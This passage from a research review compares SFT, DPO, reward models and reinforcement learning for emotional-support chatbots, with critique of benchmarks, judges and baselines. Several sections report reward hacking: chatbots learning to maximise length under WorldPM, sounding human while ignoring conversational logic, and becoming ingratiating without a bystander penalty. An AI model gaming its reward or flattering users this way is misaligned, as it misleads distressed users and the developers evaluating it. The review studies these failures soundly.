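|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, LoRA | 29.79 | 31.25 | 34.51 | 1.18 | 2.65 | 1.11 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, full | 29.79 | 30.28 | 33.11 | 1.18 | 2.65 | 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 19.84 | 21.54 | 23.16 | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 19.84 | 21.73 | 28.78 | 2.47 | 2.34 | 1.92 |
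| Gemma-2-9B, LoRA | 31.31 | 31.40 | 35.77 | 1.33 | 1.55 | 1.23 |
| Gemma-2-9B, full | 31.31 | 32.52 | 35.61 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.54 |

DPO had a higher F1 than SFT in all six comparisons and a lower bias in five. The exception was Gemma with full training, which was more biased after DPO than after SFT or with no training.

The largest difference in the table, between LLaMA's bias of 2.65 after SFT and 1.11 after DPO, is mostly due to SFT making the bias worse. The untrained model's bias was already 1.18, so DPO barely improved on it. The increase after SFT may also be partly an artefact of the measure. The calculation treats each wrong choice as a win for the chosen strategy over the correct one. It estimates a strength for each strategy from these wins, much as the Bradley-Terry model does for replies, and the bias is the standard deviation of the strengths.

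If the eight strengths average 1, the highest possible bias is $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65, which is the figure for both SFT versions of LLaMA. A model can reach this maximum by always using one strategy where it belongs and also using it in the wrong places, without completely neglecting the others. A model that used only one strategy could not have an F1 above 12.5.

DPO's advantage was clearest in the human evaluation. Three crowd workers compared 100 DPO replies with the SFT replies, and found the DPO reply more acceptable in 68% of comparisons and the SFT reply in 20%. DPO also won on sensitivity to the seeker's emotions (61% to 22%) and on effectiveness (58% to 16%). The raters agreed fairly well for such a subjective task, with kappas between 0.55 and 0.65. They did not make the labels, so the result can't be explained by GPT-4o-mini evaluating its own work, but reply length could still explain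 some of DPO's advantage.

The SFT versions may also have been weak baselines. For LoRA training, Zhao and colleagues used SFT learning rates of one millionth or less, at most a tenth of the rate that Zhang and colleagues used to fine-tune the same LLaMA model for DecoupledESC. In the full training of LLaMA and Qwen, DPO made three passes through its data and SFT made one. Both methods used the same basic settings in only two of the six comparisons, LLaMA with LoRA and Gemma with full training. DPO raised F1 by about three points in both, but it reduced bias only for LLaMA.

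### Does the search matter?

To test whether the tree search was worth the extra work, Zhao and colleagues made a simpler version of the dataset. For each supporter turn, they picked another strategy at random and had a model use it to write the rejected reply.

With these random negatives, LLaMA's F1 was 31.79, hardly better than with SFT, and its bias was 2.65 again. Gemma's F1 fell to 29.86, lower than with no training. For these two models, DPO's advantage depended on which replies they were trained to avoid. Qwen did nearly as well with random negatives (22.89) as with those from the search (23.16).

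The choice of algorithm also matters. On the same data, full training of Gemma with KTO, which learns from single replies marked as good or bad, gave an F1 of 39.73 and a bias of 0.81. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, gave an F1 of 26.67 and a bias of 2.03, clearly worse than SFT. The SimPO results don't support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that every preference method they tried beats SFT.

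They also trained DPO on different amounts of preference data: 100, 200, 300, 400 and all 423 conversations. Performance generally rose with more data, and DPO overtook SFT at 200 to 300 conversations. But they tested SFT at only one data size, so the results don't show how much it would have improved with more examples.

### Training strategy and wording separately

The pairs in ESC-Pro combine a strategy with a reply. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gives the model a confusing training signal. Suppose the rejected reply asks a question, which is the right strategy, but asks it coldly. DPO makes both the cold wording and the decision to ask a question less likely.

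One test used a version of Qwen that chose the strategy and wrote the reply in a single step. When it was trained only on pairs where the rejected reply had both the wrong strategy and poor wording, its strategy F1 was 21.69. Adding pairs where the rejected reply had the right strategy but poor wording lowered F1 to 18.76 and raised the model's empathy score from 2.34 to 2.53 out of 5. LLaMA showed the same trade-off, with a smaller gain in empathy.

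DecoupledESC avoids this by using two models, a planner that chooses a strategy based on the conversation and a writer that produces a reply using that strategy. Each model goes through SFT on ESConv, then DPO on its own set of preference pairs.

Each pair contains a mistake that a fine-tuned model made on an ESConv conversation, marked as rejected, and what the human supporter did at the same point, marked as chosen. Zhang and colleagues trained the planner on 21,370 pairs in which the mistake was an unsuitable strategy. They trained the writer on pairs in which the rejected replies lacked empathy, were premature attempts to change the mood or relied on stock phrases. They also counted misread emotions in their analysis but didn't use them to make pairs.

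In one example of an unsuitable strategy, a seeker who had lost all motivation asked whether the supporter did anything to stay motivated. The human supporter talked about their own experience, while the model asked another question. A model gave a stock reply to a seeker whose girlfriend had just left: "I understand that, I'm sorry to hear that. She should be more understanding."

The human replies are not always worth imitating, though. In the printed example of changing the mood too early, a seeker who has lost their job asks how the supporter got through a similar time. The rejected reply urges them to make a plan. The human reply recommends saving money and researching new businesses, and it doesn't acknowledge the seeker's feelings either.

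### How much the separation helped

An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored 100 replies from each version on a five-point scale. These are the results for LLaMA:

| Version of LLaMA-3.1-8B | Strategy F1 | Strategy bias | Empathy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.09 | 1.03 | 2.36 | 1.76 |
| Untrained, told to work out the seeker's emotion first | 11.35 | 1.86 | 2.56 | 1.63 |
| One model, SFT | 19.97 | 0.26 | 2.22 | 2.06 |
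| One model, DPO | 19.89 | 0.28 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| Two models, SFT | 21.36 | 0.23 | 2.39 | 1.95 |
| Two models, DPO | 22.94 | 0.15 | 2.64 | 2.17 |

With a single model, DPO improved the writing but not the choice of strategy, while with two models it improved both. Qwen's results were similar, but the improvements were smaller. With two Qwen models, DPO raised empathy from 2.40 to 2.54 and reduced bias from 0.27 to 0.22, though helpfulness fell slightly.

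Most of the improvement in strategy came from SFT, which cut LLaMA's bias from 1.03 to 0.26 before any DPO. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, SFT increased bias. The two studies used different data, and Zhang and colleagues trained harder and tested on more of the same dataset, so their models had a good chance to learn its usual mix of strategies. Whether SFT makes strategy bias worse therefore depends on how it is done.

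The prompt-only baseline weakens the claim that DPO makes replies more empathetic. When the untrained LLaMA was prompted to consider the seeker's emotion first, it scored 2.56 for empathy, against 2.64 for the best trained version. For Qwen, the scores were 2.50 and 2.54. With only 100 replies per version, differences this small are weak evidence of an improvement. The same prompt did not improve helpfulness or strategy, and training had a clear advantage on both.

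Length is a concern here too, since the writer's chosen replies average 125 characters and its rejected ones 84. Zhang and colleagues also counted errors in the finished chatbots with the same kind of automatic sorting that had produced the training pairs. By that measure, the best DPO version had no error in only 27% of its replies, about 7 percentage points more than the original SFT models.

Three licensed psychology experts preferred replies from the two-model DPO version to those from the one-model DPO version on all four qualities they rated. This supports separating strategy from wording, but it does not show whether DPO beats SFT, because the experts did not compare those two.

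*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) points out another problem, which the separation doesn't solve. Comparing whole replies or dialogues doesn't identify the earlier decision that helped. A clarifying question, for example, may only prove useful several turns later, when the seeker has explained their problem. Zhao and colleagues' search looks a few turns ahead, but the planner in DecoupledESC learns only from what one supporter happened to do next.

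### Imitating only the chosen replies

The most direct test comes from a related task. In *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite people's explanations of bad events in their lives. For example, someone who fails an exam may decide that it was all their fault, that they will always fail, and that this ruins everything. The rewritten version keeps the event but gives it a cause that is less personal, less permanent or more limited. Therapists use a similar technique, but this task involves no conversation, and nobody responds to the rewritten text.

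Zhou and colleagues made preference pairs by having models write several versions of each text. An LLM judge scored each version from 1 to 5 on four measures and averaged the scores. The best and worst versions became a pair if their averages were at least half a point apart.

Zhou and colleagues then trained one copy of DeepSeek-R1-8B on these pairs with DPO and another on the chosen versions alone with SFT. They used the same data and training settings for both. A different model, Qwen 3.5-9B, scored the results:

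| Measure, from 1 to 5 | Untrained | Change after SFT | Change after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier explanation of the event | 4.15 | +0.08 | +0.50 |
| Avoiding catastrophic language | 3.90 | +0.12 | +0.32 |
| Constructive coping | 3.51 | +0.15 | +0.70 |
| Coherence | 4.73 | −0.19 | +0.08 |

DPO's gains on the first three measures were roughly three to six times as large as SFT's, and SFT made the texts less coherent. Since both copies learned from the same chosen texts, the DPO copy seems to have learned something useful from the rejected ones.

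DPO may have done better partly because the chosen texts were only the best of several attempts by language models. SFT could only train the model to write like one of those attempts. DPO also trained it on the difference between good and bad attempts, and could push it further in that direction. The model would have learned much more from SFT if skilled therapists had written the chosen texts. Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss of coherence to forgetting, and credit DPO's reference model with preventing it, but they didn't test this. Five passes with the same settings may also have suited DPO better than SFT.

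The judge was a reasonable choice, since its rankings of 1,000 other rewritten texts correlated at 0.83 with the average ratings of three people. But it used the same four measures used to create the training pairs, so the test measured the same qualities that DPO had trained for. In a blind check without those measures, one expert chose the DPO model's output in 84 of 100 pairs, and Gemini 2.5-Flash chose it in 79. That check tested whether DPO had improved the model and did not include the SFT version.

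The measures have a limitation for people in real trouble. Zhou and colleagues warn that insisting on a healthier version of every explanation could dismiss what someone has been through.

### Opposite emotions and rewritten doctors

For EmPO, an early attempt from 2024, Sotolar and colleagues used Plutchik's wheel, a diagram that arranges emotions in opposing pairs, to choose the opposite emotions for their rejected replies. They then trained Zephyr-7B with SFT on EmpatheticDialogues, followed by DPO.

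DPO made the replies more varied. Across the 2,540 test conversations, the SFT model began its replies with 48 different words, the DPO model with 256 and people with 370. DPO also brought the chatbot's level of empathy closer to that of the human listeners, reducing the average gap on an automatic measure from 0.773 to 0.701. The improvement came from expressing emotion more like the listeners did. DPO did worse than SFT on the other two parts of the measure, exploring and interpreting the speaker's experience.

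To control for reply length, Sotolar and colleagues added a version of the untrained model with instructions and a limit that kept its replies to about 75 characters. Without these, its replies averaged 152 characters, compared with 55 after SFT and 63 after DPO. Raters educated in psychology or social work leaned towards DPO over both SFT and the shorter untrained version, though not on every quality. They overwhelmingly preferred the untrained model with its long replies. They also rated the original human replies below the chatbots', which suggests that both methods were learning from poor examples. *EmoStance* (2026) still uses Sotolar and colleagues' method, EmPO, as a baseline for preference training.

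Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, started with doctors' brief online answers. They used a language model to make the patients' questions sound more distressed and the doctors' answers more soothing. The soothing answer was the chosen reply and the original was the rejected reply. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, on this data using either SFT or DPO.

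A model built to recognise emotion scored how empathetic, comforting and reassuring the replies were. The untrained model averaged 0.54, the SFT version 0.64 and the DPO version 0.67. A prompt alone also reached 0.64, so SFT did no better than prompting on this measure.

This small gain came with a drop in word overlap with the doctors' original answers, from a BLEU-1 score of 27.3 for SFT to 23.8 for DPO. Word overlap is a crude measure of medical knowledge, but one of the printed cases also shows less medical detail in the DPO reply. When a patient describes burning pain in their feet, the SFT reply suggests nerve damage, a neurologist and a scan of the spine. The DPO reply promises an appointment and unspecified treatments, and tells the patient not to worry.

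This is unsurprising because DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers. Both answers in a pair contain the doctor's medical information, so they differ mainly in how soothing they are, and the model learns the soothing tone. SFT trains on every word of the chosen answer, including the medical advice. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in motivational interviewing, where preference training can make a chatbot counsellor more attuned to the client but less persistent about the goal.

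### Which comparisons are fair?

All five studies used the same base model for SFT and DPO, and all included an untrained or prompted model. Their other conditions differed.

| Study | Same data and amount of training | Similar reply length | Judge separate from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | In part | Not controlled | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | In part | Not controlled | In part |
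| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Not controlled | In part |
| Sotolar and colleagues | In part | Nearly | Yes |
| Tsai and Chen | Yes | Not controlled | Yes |

None of these studies meets every criterion. EmPO comes closest, although it has the crudest preference pairs. Its only clear failing is that it applied DPO on top of SFT, so the DPO model had more training. It also gives the weakest evidence for DPO, since its raters only slightly preferred DPO to SFT and liked the untrained model best. Zhou and colleagues isolate the effect of the training method best, but their task is not a conversation and only an LLM judge compared the two methods. Zhao and colleagues report the strongest result from human raters, but their study has the least equal training between the two methods.

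Still, DPO beat SFT on at least one main measure in every study, and the studies made their preference pairs in five different ways. DPO probably improves on SFT alone on the same conversations, most plausibly in choice of strategy and warmth. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the largest differences come from comparisons that didn't control for length.

None of the five studies tested whether putting the same effort into more or better SFT examples would have worked as well. The prompt-only baselines were also mostly simple.

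A larger gain from SFT than from DPO would not be unusual. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), which is about alignment data more generally, compared SFT alone and SFT with DPO added against an untuned baseline. SFT alone won 51.3% of its comparisons with the baseline and lost 14.4%. With DPO added, the win rate was 45.8%. In a direct comparison, the version with DPO did slightly better than SFT alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

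## Can a reward model learn which supportive reply is better?

With a fixed set of preference pairs, DPO can train a chatbot only on replies that people have already compared. A reward model can also score new replies, including those the chatbot writes during training, so learning can continue after the labelled pairs run out. This helps only if the reward model scores these unchecked replies correctly.

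### Learning to score like GPT-4o

Zhang, Eack and Chen tested this with PsyCoPref, their counselling dataset labelled by GPT-4o. Its 26,483 messages are most often about anxiety, depression or family conflict, and only 529 are about crises such as self-harm or domestic violence. Each message has four replies, written by models picked at random from a pool of 20 and told to answer as a psychotherapist.

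GPT-4o used seven principles for scoring. Four are basic requirements: empathy, relevance to the client, clarity and avoiding harm. The other three come from counselling theory: helping clients explore their own thoughts, supporting their autonomy, and recognising how ready they are to change.

The average scores of the two replies in a pair differ by at least one point, a large gap equivalent to one reply scoring a point higher on every principle. Zhang, Eack and Chen trained two Llama models as Bradley-Terry reward models on these pairs and tested them on 2,324 pairs from other messages.

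| Model | Share of test pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Llama-3B reward model, trained on PsyCoPref | 98.1% |
| Llama-8B reward model, trained on PsyCoPref | 97.8% |
| Nemotron-70B, general reward model | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B, general reward model | 69.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, general reward model | 57.9% |
| Llama-70B, prompted to choose | 88.2% |
| Llama-8B, prompted to choose | 80.1% |

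### Why 98% is less impressive than it looks

The test leaves out the difficult cases. For each test message, Zhang, Eack and Chen used only the highest- and lowest-scoring replies, and they dropped the message if those two were less than a point apart. This removed 967 of 3,291 messages, or 29%. A reward model can therefore score well without being able to tell a good reply from a slightly better one.

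A reward model can do well on this test by learning what makes a reply good in general. Llama-8B judged 85.5% of the test pairs correctly after training on 10,000 general-purpose pairs with no counselling data. Training on 10,000 PsyCoPref pairs instead raised this to 96.3%, but that version scored only 74.5% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with 88.8% for the version trained on general pairs. Training on an even mixture of the two produced good results on both tests.

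The reward models may also have learned a shortcut. Some of the 20 models in the pool wrote far more of the rejected replies than others, so a reward model could often pick the preferred reply by recognising a weak model's style.

Even a perfect score would only mean that the reward model always agrees with GPT-4o. The two psychotherapists who checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels would have reversed 8% and 15% of them. A reward model that copies GPT-4o almost perfectly also copies most of the labels they would have reversed.

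Accuracy is much lower when people provide the labels and all the replies come from strong models. Huang and colleagues tested their LLM judge, which uses new criteria for each turn, on 166 human-labelled pairs. The judge scored the preferred reply higher in 59.4% of pairs and lower in 29.1%, with ties in the rest. Excluding ties, it was correct 67% of the time. The method differs from a Bradley-Terry reward model, but the difficulty of the pairs probably explains much of the gap from 98%.

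*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test for general reward models and LLM judges. It uses real and simulated cases of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) that run over six sessions. The preferred reply is what the counsellor said in the original case. Language models wrote the other replies and were told to include a subtle version of something therapy clients complain about, such as not listening. Three licensed CBT practitioners checked 200 pairs and chose the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

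The 16 models tested chose the better reply in 65% to 86% of pairs. When they had to pick the counsellor's reply out of five, they were right 40% to 73% of the time. The model that did best on pairs fell from 86% to 67%. A drop is expected because the model has to get four comparisons right at once. If the comparisons were independent, 86% accuracy on each would give only about 56% accuracy overall. But choosing among several replies is closer to what a reward model does in training, so the lower figures are more relevant.

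The models were also better at spotting obvious misbehaviour by the therapist than harm from the treatment, such as a client losing hope. A reward model with this weakness could teach a chatbot to avoid rude replies but not advice that slowly makes things worse.

### From reward model to chatbot

A reward model can be useful without being right every time. Zhang, Eack and Chen compared Llama chatbots trained with ordinary DPO on the PsyCoPref pairs with chatbots trained with iterative DPO, which used the reward model to make new pairs. In each round, the chatbot wrote eight replies to each of 6,400 messages, and the reward model ranked them. The highest- and lowest-ranked replies to each message became a pair for DPO, and the updated chatbot wrote the replies for the next round.

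GPT-4o then compared each chatbot's replies with its own. These are the shares of comparisons that the chatbots won:

| Chatbot | Untrained | DPO | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, any length | 29.3% | 72.9% | 87.0% |
| Llama-8B, similar length to GPT-4o | 18.5% | 49.3% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3B, any length | 28.5% | 58.5% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3B, similar length to GPT-4o | 15.0% | 37.0% | 46.4% |

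In the similar-length rows, the chatbots were told to write about as much as GPT-4o did. With that instruction, Llama-8B trained with ordinary DPO only matched GPT-4o, so some of its earlier lead came from longer replies. But iterative DPO improved Llama-8B's win rate by about 58 points both with and without the instruction, so length is unlikely to explain most of that gain.

The reward model also made training more stable. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Eack and Chen tested the chatbots at intervals during a single pass through the data. With the fixed PsyCoPref pairs, the win rate rose and then fell, which they take as a sign of over-optimisation. With pairs made from the chatbot's own replies, the win rate was steadier. For Llama-3B it was consistently higher than with the fixed pairs, while for Llama-8B it only matched the highest win rate the fixed pairs reached. Training on a single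 batch of new replies still did much worse than iterative DPO, which used replies from the latest version of the chatbot.

None of this shows that preference training beats SFT, because Zhang, Eack and Chen did not include an SFT baseline. Fine-tuning Llama on the chosen replies alone, many of which came from larger models, might have produced a good part of the improvement.

### When one model does the labelling and the judging

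GPT-4o was one of the 20 models that wrote replies in this study. It also scored the replies to make the training pairs, judged the finished chatbots, and served as their opponent. A chatbot trained on GPT-4o's preferences has an advantage when GPT-4o is the judge. But if GPT-4o favours its own writing, the chatbots could be at a disadvantage when compared with it.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that LLM judges favoured models trained on data from the judge itself, from a model it was derived from, or from another model in the same family. This bias was harder to detect than other known biases of LLM judges.

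The therapists provide a partial check. They compared replies from Llama-8B after iterative DPO with replies from GPT-4o in 200 pairs, half of which had replies of similar length. They clearly preferred Llama overall and on nearly every principle. The exception was clarity when length was unrestricted, because Llama tended to write too much.

The therapists agreed with GPT-4o's judgement in 82.5% of cases. Even if every disagreement was a win that GPT-4o wrongly gave to Llama, and the disagreement rate was the same in both settings, Llama's win rate would still be about 70% for replies of any length and 60% for replies of similar length. So bias in the judge probably doesn't explain the whole result for iterative DPO, but it could easily explain why ordinary DPO drew with GPT-4o at similar length.

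But the therapists judged by the same seven principles, so their comparison can't show what the principles leave out. In one printed example, a client has become afraid that relatives want to kill them and that strangers are poisoning their food, and suspects that this is more than anxiety. Llama's winning reply acknowledges the fear, asks about the other symptoms and offers grounding techniques. GPT-4o's reply is similar but more general. Neither suggests a psychiatric assessment, which none of the principles explicitly requires. Zhang, Eack and Chen intend the replies as drafts for review by therapists, who could add that suggestion.

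### Familiar and unfamiliar replies

Another difficulty for a reward model is that people want different things from a companion chatbot. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to build a reward model that infers what a particular user wants before scoring a reply.

Their training data came from long conversations written by human annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each conversation, inferred the user's preferences, and wrote five replies ranging from poor (1) to excellent (5). The annotator who wrote the conversation checked the results. Gemini then rewrote replies graded 3 or below until it had an excellent version, which the team paired with a lower-scoring reply. They did not have Gemini rewrite the better replies because it often made them worse.

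The resulting reward model is a language model that writes out its reasoning about the user and then chooses between two replies. The team tested it on conversations and labels from the same annotators who had supplied the training data, and on replies written by another model, Kimi-K2. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right reply both times when shown the pair in each order, so random guessing would score 25%.

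| Model | Familiar annotators | Replies from Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained as reward model | 83.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 77.7% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as reward model | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a long prompt | 88.8% | 92.0% |

The trained 32B model's accuracy fell from 93.3% on familiar data to 69.0% on Kimi's replies. Untrained Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by almost as much, so Kimi's replies seem to be harder for Qwen to judge even without the training. The 32B model's gain from training carried over fairly well, at 12 points on Kimi's replies compared with 16 on familiar data, but the 8B model gained only 3 points on Kimi's replies. Gemini's high score suggests that the pairs were not too ambiguous to judge.

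The lower figure is probably the better guide for training a chatbot, because the chatbot is also an unfamiliar writer and each update can take its replies further from those the reward model has seen. If the reward model favours whichever reply comes first, its errors will tend to cancel out and learning will be slower, but if it consistently favours some irrelevant feature, the chatbot will learn to produce that feature.

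### High accuracy can still mislead

The latter problem appeared when the Echo-N1 team used the same pairs to train a different reward model, WorldPM-72B, which gives each reply a single score. WorldPM-72B was more accurate than the 32B model on both tests, at 98.0% and 78.3%, but the comparison isn't exact because the order of the replies can't affect a model that scores them separately.

In reinforcement learning, though, WorldPM was much worse. The chatbot's replies grew to the maximum length within a few steps, and their reward rose with their length. The team found that the chosen replies in the training data were usually longer than the rejected ones. WorldPM had learned to reward length itself, and this did not show in its test scores. The Qwen reward model, trained on the same pairs, did not cause this runaway growth.

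The project also trained judges to tell whether a person or a machine had written a message. One version saw only the message, and another also saw the conversation. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the message-only judge scored 90.6% and the other scored 31.3%. But the message-only judge was unusable for training, because the chatbot learned to sound natural while ignoring the logic of the conversation. These cases show why developers need to test a reward model by training a chatbot with it, as well as on prepared pairs.

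The finished companion chatbot, also called Echo-N1, was trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning. Its empathy reward depended on beating a middling reply by Gemini, and it received a separate reward for sounding human. In a test of replies to emotional messages, the chatbot won only 35.2% of comparisons with Qwen3-32B without this training after SFT, but 79.9% after reinforcement learning.

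The SFT baseline was poor, so this result is weaker evidence for preference training than it looks. High-quality companion conversations made up only 4.45% of the baseline's training data, and the team attributes the decline to the large share of role-play. Gemini judged the comparison and had also written and graded the replies used to train the reward model, an overlap much like GPT-4o's in PsyCoPref.

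### Rewarding a reply for fitting the question

*Empathy-R1* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward model for replies to long Chinese posts about personal problems. The reward model turns the post and the reply into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. Training made each post more similar to its human answer and less similar to three kinds of bad reply: ones with the wrong emotion, stock sentences, and answers to other posts. During GRPO, a reply earned the reward if its similarity to the post passed a fixed threshold. This can teach a chatbot to stay on the subject, but it can't distinguish between two replies that pass. Still, when 20 members of the public ranked replies from six models, they put Empathy-R1 first in 44.3% of cases, against 16.3% for the runner-up. The paper used only automatic measures to compare the full method with SFT alone. SFT alone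 scored slightly below the untrained model, but it used just 200 examples, mainly to teach a format for reasoning before the reply.

### Supporter, seeker and bystander

The reward models described so far produce one overall judgement. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the reward among three points of view. It draws on psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard's theory of the empathy cycle, in which a supporter understands someone's feelings, expresses that understanding, and the other person feels understood.

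The chatbot first writes an analysis of the seeker's situation and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini scores them with four sets of instructions:

- For the supporter's understanding, it checks whether the analysis identifies the seeker's emotions, their causes and any unspoken needs.
- For the supporter's expression, it checks whether the reply is natural, warm and suited to the seeker's feelings.
- For the seeker's reception, it takes the seeker's role and judges whether the reply would make them feel better.
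- As a bystander, it checks that the reply is clear, accurate, and free of repetition and flattery.

Wang and colleagues convert each score to a scale from 0 to 1. With $u$ for understanding, $e$ for expression, $s$ for the seeker's reception and $b$ for the bystander's score, the reward is

$$r = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{u}+\frac{1}{e}+\frac{1}{s}} - 0.5\,(1-b).$$

The first term is the harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. If the chatbot gets 0.8 for understanding and for expression but 0.2 for reception, the harmonic mean is 0.4, while an ordinary average would be 0.6. If the bystander's score is 0.6, the penalty is 0.2 and the final reward is 0.2. A well-worded reply therefore gets a low reward if it fails to move the seeker. A further penalty applies to replies longer than 768 tokens.

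*ESCRAG-R1* (2026) also divides the judgement, by having GPT-5-chat rate replies as a client, a counsellor and a judge. It uses the ratings to select 3,667 high-confidence preference pairs, so it too may leave out the pairs that are hardest to judge.

### What each part contributed

Wang and colleagues used the reward to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,000 messages from EmpatheticDialogues, to which GPT-4o had added details about the speaker and the situation. They tested the trained model on EQ-Bench3, where an LLM judge scores how models handle difficult social situations. The overall score is out of 100, and the scores for warmth and practical emotional intelligence are each out of 20.

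| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Overall | Warmth | Practical emotional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.1 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| SFT on human replies | 38.2 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| SFT on GPT-4o-mini replies | 58.8 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| General reward model | 62.3 | 11.6 | 12.2 |
| PERM | 66.6 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| PERM without understanding | 62.3 | 11.8 | 12.6 |
| PERM without expression | 66.2 | 12.1 | 13.6 |
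| PERM without reception | 65.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| PERM without bystander | 64.9 | 13.1 | 12.5 |

Rewarding the analysis made the biggest difference. Without it, PERM did no better overall than a general reward model. Removing the bystander made replies warmer but less useful, and Wang and colleagues observed that the chatbot became ingratiating with little or no bystander penalty. Expression and reception affected the overall score so little that the differences could be due to chance. When Huang and colleagues retested PERM three times with each of three judges, its EQ-Bench3 score typically varied by 0.5 to 2.5 points between runs.

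Unlike PsyCoPref, this study includes two SFT baselines, and PERM beat both by a wide margin. The baselines used the same number of training examples, but neither had very good replies to imitate. The human replies in EmpatheticDialogues are short and casual, which probably explains much of the sharp drop to 38.2. GPT-4o-mini's replies were better but still didn't improve the model overall. The chatbot learned more from GPT-4o-mini's scores of its attempts than from GPT-4o-mini's example replies. The study doesn't show how well SFT on excellent replies would have worked.

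The size of the gain also depends on the starting model. PERM raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 53.8 to 63.3, but it raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a much stronger model, only from 83.1 to 85.7.

### Did people notice the difference?

Wang and colleagues also asked 68 people to compare pairs of replies without knowing which model had written them. The paper's abstract reports a 70% preference for PERM, but the results varied with the opponent and the type of conversation. Against the untrained model, PERM won 62.5% for empathy on EmpatheticDialogues and 68.8% on EQ-Bench3. Against the model trained with the general reward model, the results were as follows:

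| Conversations | Which reply is more empathetic? | Which reply handles the situation better? |
|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| EQ-Bench3 | 66.7% | 72.2% |

In everyday conversations, people found PERM no more empathetic than the model trained with a general reward model. Its advantage was in the more complicated situations.

These percentages may also make the preference look stronger than it was. Each participant saw five cases per comparison, and Wang and colleagues recorded whichever model the participant chose more often. If people chose PERM's reply in 60% of individual cases, about 68% of them would choose it at least three times out of five. The figures in the table also match 9, 11, 12 and 13 people out of 18, which suggests that each comparison had fewer than 20 participants, so even the 72% result is uncertain.

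Huang and colleagues' retest gives firmer evidence on EQ-Bench3, because none of their three judges had provided PERM's rewards. All three scored PERM higher than untrained Qwen2.5-7B, by 2.8 to 6.5 points. But on two tests with longer conversations, some judges scored it less than two points higher and others scored it lower. PERM had learned only from single replies to an opening message, which don't require a chatbot to notice how the user reacted to its last reply.

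## Does reinforcement learning over whole conversations add more?

Suppose the supporter uses their second message to ask the person whose sister stopped speaking to them after the funeral, "What were things like between you before?" The question brings no immediate relief, but the answer may reveal an old quarrel, and in the sixth message the supporter can then suggest something that fits. A rater who compares only the second replies can't see this later benefit and may well prefer a comforting sentence.

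Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *EMPA* that replies can each seem supportive yet add up to a conversation that drifts away from what the person needs.

Reinforcement learning can in principle address both problems. The chatbot holds a complete conversation and receives a score at the end, and training makes the replies in high-scoring conversations more likely. This takes thousands of conversations, and nobody can ask thousands of distressed people to talk to a half-trained chatbot, so a language model plays the seeker.

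### An early attempt with single replies

Before language models could convincingly play a person seeking support, researchers applied reinforcement learning to one reply at a time. *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced PARTNER, a model that edits a peer supporter's post to make it more empathic. The posts came from TalkLife, a large online support platform. PARTNER could insert a sentence, replace one, or stop editing. Its reward combined the increase in empathy with measures of fluency, coherence and fit to the seeker's post.

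In the supervised stage, Sharma and colleagues deleted the most empathic sentences from empathic replies and trained the model to put them back. After this stage alone, the model's edits raised empathy by 0.75 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Reinforcement learning increased the gain to 1.64 points.

But the same classifier supplied the reward and measured the result, and it was only about 80% accurate. Word overlap with experts' rewrites, a crude but separate measure, rose much less, from 0.128 to 0.139. Graduate students in clinical psychology still preferred the experts' rewrites to PARTNER's in 80% to 90% of comparisons.

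### Learning from a simulated user

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, moved from single posts to whole conversations. They started with Qwen2.5-7B and 500 scenarios about matters such as academic stress and conflict with other people. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user. Training went like this:

1. The simulator receives a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention that the chatbot can't see.
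2. The simulated user opens the conversation, and the chatbot replies.
3. DeepSeek-V3 reasons about how this person would take the reply, writes down the person's thoughts, and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100.
4. It writes the user's next message to match the new score.
5. The conversation continues until the user reaches the emotional goal, the score falls to zero, or ten turns have passed.
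6. The final score, divided by 100, becomes the reward for the whole conversation. PPO or GRPO then updates the chatbot.

Some versions of the chatbot also had to write a plan before each reply, about the user's feelings and the best way to respond. Wang and colleagues call these thinking models. A reply without a properly marked plan earned no reward.

The test used the same kind of simulated user. A conversation counted as a success if the emotion score reached the top of the scale and as a failure if it ended below 10. The last column shows scores for everyday chat, which was not part of the training.

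| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Final emotion score | Successes | Failures | Score in everyday chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, no thinking | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
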